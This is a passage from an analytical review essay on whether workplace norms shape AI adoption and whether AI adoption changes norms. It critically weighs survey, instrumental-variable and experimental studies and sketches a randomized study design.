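Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether (2025), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture*, set out to study influence in both directions. They planned to run the same questionnaire in three waves between 29 January and 9 July 2025. One group consisted of students, teachers and administrators at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany, and the other of people in business, recruited largely through LinkedIn.

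A strength of Hümmer and colleagues' plan is that it asks about culture and AI use in three waves, the minimum for a random-intercept model. They didn't plan to use that model, though, and instead proposed comparing averages between groups and waves, along with regressions and models that let each person change at a different rate. These methods can describe how attitudes change but can't show which change caused the other, and the plan contains no lottery or instrumental variable that could.

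The sample also includes hardly any organisation in which researchers could observe a shared norm, because the academic group comes from one campus and the business group from unrelated workplaces. People could join or leave between waves, so a change in the average may reflect a change in who answered. Hümmer and colleagues describe the pauses between waves as about eight weeks, but by their own dates the first lasted about six weeks and the second ten. Cross-lagged effects depend on the length of the gap, so even a suitable model would have had to allow for the difference.

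The paper's example data are synthetic, so it contains no evidence about people and does not count as evidence against determinism. Parts of it still read like a report of results, such as the claim that "the findings reveal mutual adaptation mechanisms".

The results came later and were more limited than the plan suggested. *Cultural Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Cummings-Koether, Durner and colleagues, 2025) reported on the first wave, which had 21 participants of nine nationalities. It measured national cultural values and how often participants said they used AI, but not the norms of any organisation. It concluded that language and age significantly affect adoption, but one survey of 21 people can't support that causal claim.

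*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, also spelled Hümmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third wave, which had 23 participants from the campus community. It includes no statistical tests and leaves the results on culture for a separate article. All 23 participants used ChatGPT, so differences between them couldn't be due to whether they used it. At most 21 people can have taken part in all three waves, and a random-intercept model would have to estimate 20 variances, covariances and effects from their answers.

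### What an adequate study would need

The number of teams a study needs depends on how small an effect it has to detect. As a rule of thumb, comparing two equal groups takes about 16/d² teams in each, where d is the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations. If access to AI changes a norm by 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 180 teams with access and 180 without.

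The other direction takes many more. Suppose α is 0.2. A short message that strengthens the norm by 0.3 standard deviations would change AI use by only 0.06, and detecting that would take over 4,400 teams in each group. A push that strengthened the norm by a full standard deviation would change AI use by 0.2, which takes 400 teams in each group. A study of both directions therefore needs about 800 teams and a powerful way to change a norm. It could work as follows:

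1. **Choose one norm in advance**, such as the expectation that people take hard questions to a colleague first. State how large a change would matter and how long it should take.
2. **Recruit about 800 teams from at least 100 organisations**, and measure the norm and AI use at least twice before changing anything.
3. **Hold two separate lotteries.** The first decides which teams get a new AI agent early. The second decides which teams' managers spend several months openly asking for help and thanking people who give it. About a quarter of the teams will get both, a quarter neither, and the rest one or the other.
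4. **Survey the teams every month for at least 18 months.** Ask people about their colleagues' expectations, take AI use from company records and estimate hidden use separately.
5. **Record changes to the AI itself**, including its model, settings, permissions and built-in instructions, so that the results can show whether teams with different norms alter the tool in different ways.
6. **Put fieldworkers in a few teams from each group**, without telling them the survey results.

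Few companies would leave half their teams without a new agent for 18 months. They could instead give it to every team and randomly assign how independently it works, with some teams approving every step and others checking only the finished result. This would measure the effect of the agent's independence, which may influence norms more than access to AI does.

The second lottery would be the hardest to get right. Managers who spend months encouraging people to ask each other for help may also leave them less time for AI, or make them think that using it is unwelcome. A gentler push would avoid this but might not change the norm enough to measure its effect. Researchers could test for this problem by including some teams whose managers spend the same amount of time encouraging something unrelated, such as punctuality. If AI use falls just as much in those teams, the norm about asking for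 help did not cause the drop.

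## Whether existing norms decide how AI is taken up

The second lottery in that plan would test claim A, that existing norms affect AI adoption. The large studies of AI adoption have mostly measured something close to a norm rather than norms themselves, such as whether employees have a say in decisions or whether managers encourage AI, and have usually measured it at the same time as AI use. A determinist would explain differences in adoption by how exposed people's jobs are to AI, so the case for norms depends on how much of those differences they explain beyond exposure.

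### How far exposure goes

Henseke used a 2024 face-to-face survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Among the fifth of workers in the occupations least exposed to generative AI, 1.5% used it at work, compared with nearly 25% of the most exposed fifth. Exposure predicted use in all but three countries.

This result supports determinism, although three-quarters of even the most exposed workers weren't using AI. Part of the link also comes from who holds the exposed jobs. Among people of the same age, sex and country, one standard deviation more exposure went with 10.1 percentage points more use. The figure fell to 6.6 points when Henseke also controlled for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 with industry, workplace size and employment status added. A determinist could fairly object that controlling for computer use removes part of what exposure measures, since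 people in exposed jobs use computers because of the work they do.

Henseke also measured employees' influence by asking how often they helped to improve work processes, influenced important decisions, applied their own ideas and were consulted before their employer set objectives. Within the same occupation, one standard deviation more influence added 1.6 points to the effect of exposure. If the average effect is 4.9 points, it would be about 6.5 for employees one standard deviation above average in influence and 3.3 for those one standard deviation below. This comparison is rough because the 4.9 and 1.6 estimates come from different samples, but it suggests that the same technical potential leads to about twice as much use where employees have more influence.

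A habit of consulting people is closer to a norm than a software budget is, but these questions measured a practice rather than a norm. Employers may also consult the people who show the most initiative, and those people may be the first to try AI anyway. The pattern also did not hold between countries. Exposed workers took up AI more readily in some countries than in others, and the difference depended mainly on how many people there used computers nearly all the time. This suggests that equipment and the kind of work people do matter more than norms at the national level.

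Henseke does not settle whether firms influence workers' use of AI or workers influence firms'. Firms may invest in AI, which enables their staff to use it, or staff may start using it and prompt firms to adopt it formally. Both may also respond to a third factor, such as good digital infrastructure.

### Encouragement from employers

Henseke's survey couldn't show what employers did to encourage or restrict AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has better evidence, from a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers. They all worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, so differences in exposure can explain less of the variation among them.

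Where employers offered no encouragement, AI tools or training, about 40% of workers had used an AI chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers offered all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. The 40% supports determinism, because those workers took up AI without any help from their employer. The gap between the two groups suggests that employers can make a large difference. But some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already using them, or because the work suited chatbots unusually well.

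The same problem affects comparisons between countries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of the Americans and 32% of the Europeans used generative AI for their jobs. Across the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the gap among employees averaged 10.9 points. Differences in age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size accounted for 6.1 points of it, and employer encouragement accounted for nearly all of the rest. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?*, all these factors together account for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries.

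"Account for" here refers to a calculation that multiplies the difference between the shares of American and European workers who get encouragement by the difference in AI use between Americans who get it and those who don't. Suppose 50% of Americans and 30% of Europeans get encouragement, and AI use is 24 percentage points higher among encouraged Americans. Encouragement then accounts for 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 points, which is the whole of the remaining gap. The result would be the same if managers had encouraged only teams that had already taken up AI by themselves, so it doesn't show that encouragement increases AI use.

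Press coverage left out some of this caution. In the Euronews article *Why is Europe falling behind the US on AI adoption at work?*, Desmarais (2026) wrote that American workers were more likely to adopt AI "after" encouragement from their managers, but the survey can't show which came first.

Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, gives a reason to suspect that encouragement to use AI and actual AI use have a common cause. American shops adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years before European ones, and streaming services reached Europe five years after their American launch. Managers' attitudes to AI cannot explain those delays. Whatever caused them, perhaps differences in management, regulation or market size, may also explain why the United States now has more of both.

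Bick and colleagues found that encouragement and access to tools strongly predicted AI use, but training did not. This favours an explanation based on norms, because training should have helped if lack of skill were the main obstacle. Encouragement may work partly by making people feel that using AI is acceptable, though it comes from management and is not yet a norm among colleagues.

Henseke puts more weight than Bick and colleagues do on workers' own skills and influence, but the two accounts may describe the same firms. An employer who consults staff about their work may also encourage them to try new tools. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to survey the same workers about both consultation and encouragement.

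### Who notices a clear strategy

Makridis followed more than 30,000 American employees through Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. Over that time, the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% to 27.4%. Employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were 27 percentage points more likely to use it that often, after Makridis adjusted for characteristics such as age and education.

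A plan is a policy, but the surveys also asked about things closer to norms, including respect at work, concern for employees' wellbeing and trust in leadership. Of these, only trust still clearly predicted frequent use when Makridis analysed them together with the plan, at 1.6 points per standard deviation. About 26% of employees now report a clear plan, which gives that yes-or-no answer a standard deviation of 0.44. The plan is therefore associated with a difference of about 12 points per standard deviation, seven times as much as trust.

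Makridis suspects that employees use their managers' day-to-day behaviour to judge whether there is a clear strategy. Employees who had received meaningful feedback in the past week were more likely to report a clear strategy, even after adjustment for the other workplace measures. If Makridis is right, some of the 27 points may reflect norms.

However, using AI could make people more likely to notice a strategy. Imagine a company that emails the same AI plan to all 100 of its staff, 30 of whom already use AI frequently. If 60% of the frequent users remember the email and 30% of the others do, 39 people will report a clear plan and 61 won't. Frequent users make up 46% of the first group (18 of 39) and 20% of the second (12 of 61). A survey would show a gap of 26 points, almost exactly what Makridis found, even though the plan had no effect on anyone.

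Other results suggest that something like this happens. Graduates were about 10 points more likely than other employees to report a clear plan, and people became more likely to report one when their trust in leadership rose. Senior leaders, who often write the plan, were about twice as likely as ordinary employees to use AI frequently by late 2025, and rank isn't among the study's main controls. People who thought technology would probably eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 points more likely to use AI frequently. It seems at least as likely that using AI shows people how much of their job it can do as that fear of AI makes them use it.

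The repeated surveys don't settle whether existing norms decide how AI is taken up, because Makridis used them mainly to study engagement and burnout. When the analysis compared the same people over time, frequent AI use went with slightly higher engagement (an extra 0.06 standard deviations) if they reported a clear plan. The corresponding result for burnout disappeared.

The pattern reappeared among people who changed jobs. For them, frequent AI use without a clear plan went with burnout 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a clear plan offset 0.23 of this. The surveys didn't identify employers, so Makridis inferred a job change when someone's reported time with their employer fell by more than a year. These results may help a manager worried about exhausted staff, but they provide little evidence about why people take up AI. Makridis doesn't claim to have established causes, and names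 reverse causality as one of the main difficulties.

### Remote work before ChatGPT

In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) asked whether American firms that hired more remote workers in 2021 and most of 2022 later adopted more generative AI. Schubert measured adoption by how many of the firms' job advertisements mentioned generative AI in the year to September 2024. The remote hiring came before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have resulted from using ChatGPT.

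Firms keen on new technology might adopt both, so Schubert needed an outside reason for some to hire more remote workers than others. The reason was competition for staff. If other employers in a city can let people work from home, a firm has to offer the same or risk losing its employees, but only if its own work can be done from home. Schubert's instrument multiplies the share of remote-capable jobs in the firm's local labour markets by the share in the firm itself, both measured in 2019. With invented numbers, it works like this:

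| | City where 50% of jobs could be remote | City where 30% could be |
|---|---|---|
| Office firm, 80% remote-capable | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Factory firm, 20% remote-capable | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Being in the first city adds 0.16 for the office firm but only 0.04 for the factory. Schubert controls separately for the type of city and the type of firm, so only the extra 0.12 identifies the effect. That extra can't be explained just by some cities, or some firms, being more technically minded. Another explanation would need a reason, other than remote work, why office firms in particular would be more inclined towards AI in cities like the first.

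Schubert estimated that 10 points more remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points. Comparing occupations within the same firm gave an estimate of 0.7 points. An alternative instrument based on commuting times gave broadly similar but less precise results. The remote hiring predicted by the main instrument was not linked to changes in firms' hiring for AI skills between 2017 and 2019, before the pandemic, which makes a lasting enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation.

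The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. At the average firm, about 0.1% of advertisements mentioned generative AI, so a rise of 0.4 percentage points would be four times the usual level. The estimate reflects firms whose remote hiring responded to competition, and these firms may be unusual. Excluding the technology sector halves the estimate across firms but barely changes the estimate within firms.

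Remote work could affect AI adoption through norms. Colleagues who seldom meet may expect each other to write things down and solve problems alone, and both habits would make an AI assistant easier to use. If norms were the main route, the effect should be weaker at firms whose leaders disliked remote work enough to order people back to the office. In comparisons across firms, the effect was more than twice as strong at those firms. Comparisons between occupations within firms showed no such difference.

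Schubert explains this in terms of costs. In a simplified model, earlier remote work makes a firm more likely to adopt AI if

Δc + g·ρ·D > g·r

Here Δc is how much cheaper AI is to install because the firm has already invested in remote work, and g is how much work AI can take over. ρ is how badly remote work harms coordination, D is how much the work depends on coordinated decisions, and r is the benefit of doing the work remotely. Firms that order staff back to the office probably have a high ρ or a low r, so they gain more from handing work to AI. Norms could affect ρ, since some teams expect quick replies and others don't, but the model works without including norms.

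The instrument can't isolate norms either. Remote work led firms to hire more managers and data specialists, and firms told investors that it also required new data systems and security. Any of these changes could have made AI easier to adopt. Job advertisements also reflect only official adoption and miss employees who quietly use chatbots, whose behaviour probably depends more on what colleagues think.

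Schubert's result therefore counts against the idea that a technology's properties alone determine who adopts it, because firms' earlier choices also mattered. But those choices were themselves about technology. Schubert's "ladder" is much like Heilbroner's sequence of technologies, applied to a single firm, so a soft determinist could easily accept it.

### What colleagues think of AI users

Experiments on approval and disapproval come closer to measuring norms. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, people judged AI users more harshly than those who asked a colleague for help or used other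 software, so they were not simply disapproving of getting help.

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed engineers identical code and varied only whether they were told that its writer had used AI. Engineers who were told this rated the writer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. This might help explain why, in Henseke's data, men in the most exposed occupations were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation. Women who expect a harsher judgement have more reason to avoid AI, or to avoid mentioning it to a survey interviewer.

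Disapproval in an experiment doesn't prove that anyone uses AI less because of it. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that Reif took up the subject after meeting employees who hesitated to use AI for social reasons, not because of its output, but this is anecdotal. Almog (2026) tested the effect on behaviour in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. A human-resources specialist would review their results and help to decide which 30% could return at double the pay.

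In one experiment, freelancers who could switch to an AI's answer knew that a specialist had been told to judge how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted job. Some freelancers, chosen at random, learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while the others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched. Freelancers whose AI use was private switched in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for those whose use was visible. Those whose use was visible were also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%), so they gave up correct answers to avoid looking dependent on AI.

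This is the best evidence for claim A, because random assignment rules out good management, enthusiasm for technology and reverse causality as explanations. Almog varied whether anyone could enforce the norm, but left the norm itself unchanged. If freelancers hadn't expected disapproval, or hadn't cared about it, making their AI use visible should have had little effect. Telling them that the specialist already knew of their good record didn't remove the effect. When freelancers chose a quality to feature in their public feedback, they were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement if the feedback would also mention their AI use.

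The experiment has clear limits as a model of an office. The freelancers were strangers to the specialist and to each other, so their expectations came from elsewhere. They also saw a recommendation each time, whereas an office worker first has to decide to open a chatbot. In an established team, people might worry less because colleagues know their work, or more because they will have to keep working with those colleagues.

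Almog later asked returning freelancers to rate each other. Their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with, and they were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly. They still treated three extra uses of the AI's advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though they had all just done the same job with AI. Disapproval may therefore persist as more people use AI. An earlier poster by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, suggests that it might shrink, because evaluators who didn't use AI themselves were reported to be less likely to hire people who did.

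It is still unclear whether approval from managers or from colleagues matters more. Almog's freelancers reacted to a specialist with influence over their pay, and the penalty they imposed as raters shows that peers can disapprove too. But the experiment didn't vary the two kinds of approval separately. Surveys about encouragement cover only encouragement from employers. In Yalcinkaya and Bidwell's review, the leading individual influences on AI use are trust in the technology and fear of losing one's job, and approval by colleagues has no separate category. A company could separate the two effects by truthfully telling some teams that their managers approve of AI, others that their colleagues do, others both, and others neither.

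### Mandates, display and concealment

Managers can require AI use without changing what colleagues think of it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes companies that tell people to use AI while "employees are penalizing each other for being honest about it". Atlassian sells teamwork software and offers advice on the problem, so its research deserves less weight than the experiments, but its findings agree with theirs. Atlassian recommends that people present their AI use as a benefit to the team instead of a way to save their own time.

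A worker who faces both a mandate to use AI and disapproving colleagues has a reason to let the manager see them using it and hide it from everyone else. Almog cites research by Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), who found that people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. The studies by Henseke, Makridis, and Bick and colleagues all rely on workers' self-reports, so concealment may distort their results.

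Mandates can create the opposite error if people use AI mainly to be seen using it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, somebody who opened a chatbot once to satisfy a manager would count among the 93% who had used one. Daily use is harder to explain this way. It was four times as common in workplaces with encouragement, tools and training as in those with none of these. Use for show may therefore inflate the number of people who have ever used AI, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between employers.

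Tracking software can make AI use as visible as it was in Almog's experiment, and the effect of that visibility should depend on the organisation's norms. Where colleagues see AI use as a sign of a lack of confidence, people will probably use it less when others can see. They might use it more on a team where people reproach each other for not asking Claude first. Repeating Almog's experiment at a company like Anthropic would show whether the effect reverses. If it did, the same software would have opposite effects in two organisations because of their norms, which soft determinists would find hard to explain.

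### Delay or lasting difference

A hard determinist would say that nearly all of these differences only delay an outcome determined by exposure. Makridis found that the link between exposure and frequent AI use grew stronger from 2023 to early 2026, as a determinist would expect. But frequent use almost tripled over the same period, which would widen the percentage-point gap between more and less exposed jobs even if the ratio between their rates of use stayed the same.

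Differences between countries are also growing. Bick and colleagues report that the share of EU firms using AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, while the standard deviation between countries rose from 4.9 to 10 points. This looks like evidence against convergence, but a simple delay would produce it too. Suppose the odds of using AI double every year in two countries, and the second is two years behind:

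| Use in the leading country | Use in the country two years behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points |

The gap widens until adoption is well under way and then almost disappears. A fifth of European firms were using AI in 2025, so a widening gap can't show whether the differences will last.

For now, exposure predicts who uses AI better than norms do, and norms seem to have a smaller effect on how freely people use it. Making AI use visible reduced reliance on it by about 14% among the freelancers in Almog's study. The differences between employers in Denmark are much larger, but they reflect tools, training and whatever led employers to provide them, as well as encouragement, so norms can't explain all of the 53 points. This evidence supports the soft determinist version of claim A, in which norms affect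 the pace and detail of adoption, more clearly than the stronger version found in social shaping and mutual adaptation.

Norms may have a more lasting influence on what people use AI for. Among the AI users in Makridis's study, about 37% used it to automate basic tasks, whether their trust in their leaders was high or low. But 37% of those with high trust used it to learn new things, compared with 28% of those with low trust. People who trust their leaders may feel safer showing that they don't know something, or they may have jobs with more to learn. If trust is the reason, two firms could have the same number of AI users and still differ in how much their staff learn from AI.

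## Reported changes in norms after AI was introduced

The views differ more over whether the same AI changes norms in the same way everywhere than over claim B, that AI adoption changes norms. Most of the evidence is people's own accounts of what has changed at work, and few researchers have questioned the same people before and after AI arrived.

Xiao and colleagues studied a remote organisation that assembles temporary teams to build business software. In February and March 2023, when the organisation had just begun to introduce AI coding assistants, they interviewed 15 of its engineers, managers, designers and consultants about what went wrong in their teams and whether AI might help. They interviewed ten of them again two years later.

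In 2023, people complained that they couldn't tell when a colleague had stopped contributing, and that messages got lost between people who rarely met. One developer had done nothing for more than a sprint (a short period of planned work) before a teammate looked at his code and found out. They hoped AI would act as a coordinator. It could warn a team that it was a week behind, flag that somebody had gone quiet, or show a manager that communication had fallen two weeks in a row. One engineer worried that a manager might misread such a signal and fire someone over it.

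By 2025, people used ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot mostly on their own, to write code and documents faster. An attempt to use AI to match people to teams failed because the AI couldn't judge how they would get on. AI note-takers recorded meetings, but people still used email and chat to keep each other informed.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that three norms had changed. People now expected each other to work efficiently with AI, treated open and responsible use of it as a mark of professionalism, and accepted colleagues who used it. The first change has the best support. An engineer said that a feature that used to take about a day to code now took four hours, and that "expectation is now very high from managers and team members". The comment is evidence of a changed norm, as well as faster work, because it describes what other people expect. A technical architect at the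 same organisation called AI an "absolute necessity" for anyone who wanted to keep up. Together, the two comments suggest a possible closed loop (claim C), in which AI raises the speed that colleagues expect and people then keep using AI because they need it to reach that speed.

The norm on being open about AI use is less clear. The architect thought it "absolutely unimportant" how somebody had produced a piece of work, as long as they could explain it and understood its implications. Someone could meet that standard without ever mentioning AI. A designer thought there would be an issue only if people hid their use of AI and something then went wrong.

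### How far the interviews can be trusted

The study has better evidence of disappointed hopes than of changed norms. The interviewers asked about frustrations and hopes in 2023, so they could compare those answers with what happened later. They didn't set out to measure how fast colleagues expected each other to work, or whether people thought they should disclose AI use. In 2025, they asked whether AI had changed team culture, and efficiency was one of the norms they had in mind. The evidence that norms changed therefore comes mostly from people's memories, and the wording of the question may have influenced what they recalled. The architect, the engineer and the designer supplied nearly all the quotations about changed norms, although Xiao and colleagues describe the perception that AI was no longer optional as consistent across participants.

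Five people didn't return for the second round, because they didn't reply or couldn't find a time. Three of them were project or product managers, who would have been well placed to judge whether communication had improved. One of the three had said "My job in this team is people." Those who returned averaged about 19 years' experience, compared with 12 for those who didn't, and senior people may feel less pressure to work fast than juniors do.

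The organisation was also an unusually early adopter, and Xiao and colleagues recruited participants through referrals and the company's own contacts. People who liked AI in 2023 may have accepted their colleagues' use of it from the start, in which case that norm hardly changed. At a more sceptical company, introducing AI might have strengthened disapproval of its use.

Without a comparison group, it's also hard to say how much AI contributed to the higher expectations. Clients might have demanded faster work in those two years anyway. The engineer's view that AI was responsible is plausible, but he couldn't know what managers would have expected without it.

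The disappointed hopes are evidence for technological determinism. People had hoped for help with collaboration but got tools for individual work, and their habits then followed what the tools did well. Xiao and colleagues say the early hopes did not directly shape later practice. A social-shaping theorist could reply that this outcome still depended on a human choice, because software companies had chosen to build assistants for individuals. A study of one organisation can't show whether the same tools produced the same norms elsewhere.

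### Better, worse or the same

Gallup's polling covers far more workplaces and includes a comparison group, but asks a much vaguer question. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees, 41% of whom said that their organisation had integrated AI. Meinen and Mulherin, in *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture*, compared what employees with and without AI in their organisations said about how its culture had changed over the past year:

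| Culture over the past year | AI not adopted | AI adopted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 59% | 51% | −8 points |
| Improved | about 20.5% | 24% | +3.5 points |
| Worsened | about 20.5% | 25% | +4.5 points |

Gallup then asked employees in adopting organisations who had noticed a change how far technology was responsible, and 46% said somewhat or a great deal. Since 49% of employees in those organisations had noticed a change, about 23% of all employees there (0.46 × 0.49) had noticed one and thought technology was at least somewhat responsible.

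With a sample this large, the 8-point difference is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI. A new chief executive might buy AI and reorganise every department in the same year. Gallup also asks employees whether their organisation has adopted AI, and those who follow company news closely may be more likely to notice both the AI and a change in culture. Other problems would make the difference too small. Some firms adopted AI well before the past year, so any early change in their culture wouldn't be counted, and people in the comparison group may have been using AI on their own.

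The 23% doesn't measure AI's effect either, because it depends on employees' opinions about what caused the change, and the question also covered automation and robots. Suppose that in adopting organisations, 41 employees in 100 would have noticed a change anyway, and another 8 noticed one because of AI. If those 8 credited technology, and 15 of the 41 did so by mistake, the result would be 23%. It would also be 23% if AI had changed the culture for all 23 and these organisations would otherwise have been unusually stable.

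The nearly even split between better and worse doesn't necessarily mean that AI had opposite effects on norms, since employees were judging the change and two people can judge the same change differently. The split is therefore compatible with technological determinism, which has to predict which norms will change but not whether people will like it. At Anthropic, one senior engineer was sad that junior people brought fewer questions, while another employee was glad not to be taking up colleagues' time. In Gallup's survey, the first might have answered "worse" and the second "better", although both described people asking each other less.

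An even split among employees could also mean either that culture improved at half of the changing workplaces and worsened at the other half, or that every workplace has employees of both opinions. Only the first would count against determinism, and Gallup's published figures don't distinguish between the two.

Employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI use were more likely to say that the culture had improved (31%, compared with 21% of the rest). Mutual adaptation would predict that local conditions matter, but this is weak evidence for it because good management could again explain both the support for AI and the reported improvement.

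Candelon, Chu and Ha (2021), in *A.I. won’t break your company’s culture—and it might even boost morale*, reported much more positive results from an older survey of over 2,000 managers by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG. Of those involved in AI projects, 59% reported better collaboration. This rose to 78% among those who said that AI had made teams more efficient and improved their decisions. However, the managers had often chosen the AI themselves and would have found it easier to notice its successes. The 78% figure also leaves out projects that disappointed them. The survey was conducted before ChatGPT, when AI at work mostly made predictions or recommendations.

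Candelon and colleagues describe how Rexel, a French distributor, gave its sales staff an AI tool that suggested which promotions to offer customers. New salespeople used to pester experienced colleagues for ideas, but they stopped as the tool improved, which delighted the experienced staff.

### Asking AI first

MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) reports on a survey by Clutch, a marketplace for business services, of 669 US workers who regularly use AI. In October 2026, 45% took a work question to AI first, 16% to a co-worker and 9% to a manager. One in three had noticed less mentoring. Although 57% said AI had created silos on their teams, 90% said they collaborated as much as before AI or more. Respondents may have had different things in mind when they answered about silos and collaboration, since someone can stop asking colleagues small questions and still go to as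 many meetings.

These answers describe practices, but a survey by the AI vendor Use.ai comes closer to describing a norm. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026), 49% of 10,417 workers in several regions said that managers and colleagues expect or assume that they have asked AI before bringing a question to them. This is the same expectation as "have you asked Claude?" at Anthropic, but reported by thousands of people. In addition, 56% of those surveyed said that AI had made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something. The figure was 71% among workers aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and over.

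However, Use.ai asked people what they thought others expected, and they could be wrong. Junior staff may expect impatience from senior colleagues who would be happy to help. The survey was also run only once, so the change it reports depends on people's memories. Its finding that 37% had pretended to know something at work in the past six months doesn't show much about AI, since people did this long before chatbots.

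People may well have started turning to AI instead of colleagues before norms about asking for help changed, since asking a chatbot in private avoids the risk of looking less competent or owing a favour that can come with asking a colleague. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in office and other knowledge work whether they would seek help from colleagues in a series of imagined situations, some involving AI and some not. Participants were less inclined to do so when they imagined having worked with AI, especially to brainstorm. The drop was smaller among managers than among non-managers, and participants were more inclined to seek help when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace.

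The comparison is better than in the surveys because the researchers varied the use of AI themselves. However, participants reported only what they think they would do in an imaginary job, and the study didn't test whether anyone would disapprove. Chow and colleagues also cite earlier research by Cleavenger and others, which found that norms about helping had more effect on whether people sought help than the task or their self-esteem did. If that is still true, a team with a strong norm of helping should keep more of its habit of seeking help after AI arrives. That would support the weak version of mutual adaptation, in which local conditions alter a technology's effects, but these surveys can't test it because they didn't measure teams' norms before AI arrived.

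Even Anthropic's study of its own staff has this gap. The *Claude at Work Survey* covers which tasks people use Claude for, how productive it makes them and how much they can delegate, but not norms, mentoring or asking colleagues for help. Employees recalled that Claude had been involved in 28% of their work a year earlier, compared with 59% at the time of the survey, but the study has no such figure, even a recalled one, for how often they had asked colleagues for help. All the evidence about social changes comes from interviews with the first 53 people who responded, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have responded soonest.

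Later events at Anthropic suggest that managers took the change seriously. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reported that Fiona Fung's team had begun to find working mostly with agents lonely. The company responded with hackathons and with lunches at which engineers programmed in pairs and showed each other how they used Claude Code. A spokesperson said that pair programming used to be mainly a way to work through a hard problem but is increasingly a way to see how a colleague uses the tools. Ribeiro and colleagues found software teams elsewhere trying out shared prompt writing and using AI in group discussions.

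People who had stopped asking each other about code started teaching each other about AI. In Leonard-Barton's account of mutual adaptation, the loneliness would be a misalignment that Anthropic addressed by changing the organisation. But managers arranged the lunches, so they are evidence of a policy and not yet of a norm.

### Effort and credit

Higher expectations about speed may also have started as a habit. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, their Harvard Business Review article as reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports that generative AI led people to work faster, take on a wider range of tasks and work during more hours of the day. Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school writes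 in an account of the study that people often did this without being asked.

If nobody asked for the extra effort, it was at first only a practice. The engineer in Xiao and colleagues' study may have been describing the next stage, when managers and colleagues are used to the faster pace and begin to count on it. A descriptive norm could plausibly become an injunctive one this way, but the two accounts come from different companies.

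The evidence about credit is mostly anecdotal. At Anthropic, an engineer who normally worked on back-end software surprised designers by building a complex user interface with Claude. The engineer gave Claude the credit, telling them, "I just prompted it." A respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) worried that people would assume AI had written the code and discount the respondent's contribution. In Xiao and colleagues' study, an engineer admitted to being "kind of jealous" when a product manager used AI to make a working front end, because building one that quickly had once set engineers apart.

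All three cases suggest that AI has made credit harder to assign. They don't show that any group has agreed on a new way to assign it, for example on whether directing an AI well deserves as much praise as writing good code. An old norm may have weakened without a new one replacing it.

### Whether colleagues approve

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) measured approval of AI use without asking engineers to describe it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, they had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. They randomly labelled the author of each piece as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Reviewers thought less of the code and its author when the author was labelled junior, but the AI label made no detectable difference.

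Nearly 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and they rated their comfort with disclosing this at 6.17 out of 7. The result contrasts with the 9% competence penalty that Acar, Gai and colleagues found among engineers. Butler and colleagues explain that the earlier study took place at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted AI. Reviewers there who hadn't adopted AI marked authors down by 0.46 standard deviations for using it, compared with 0.02 among reviewers who had.

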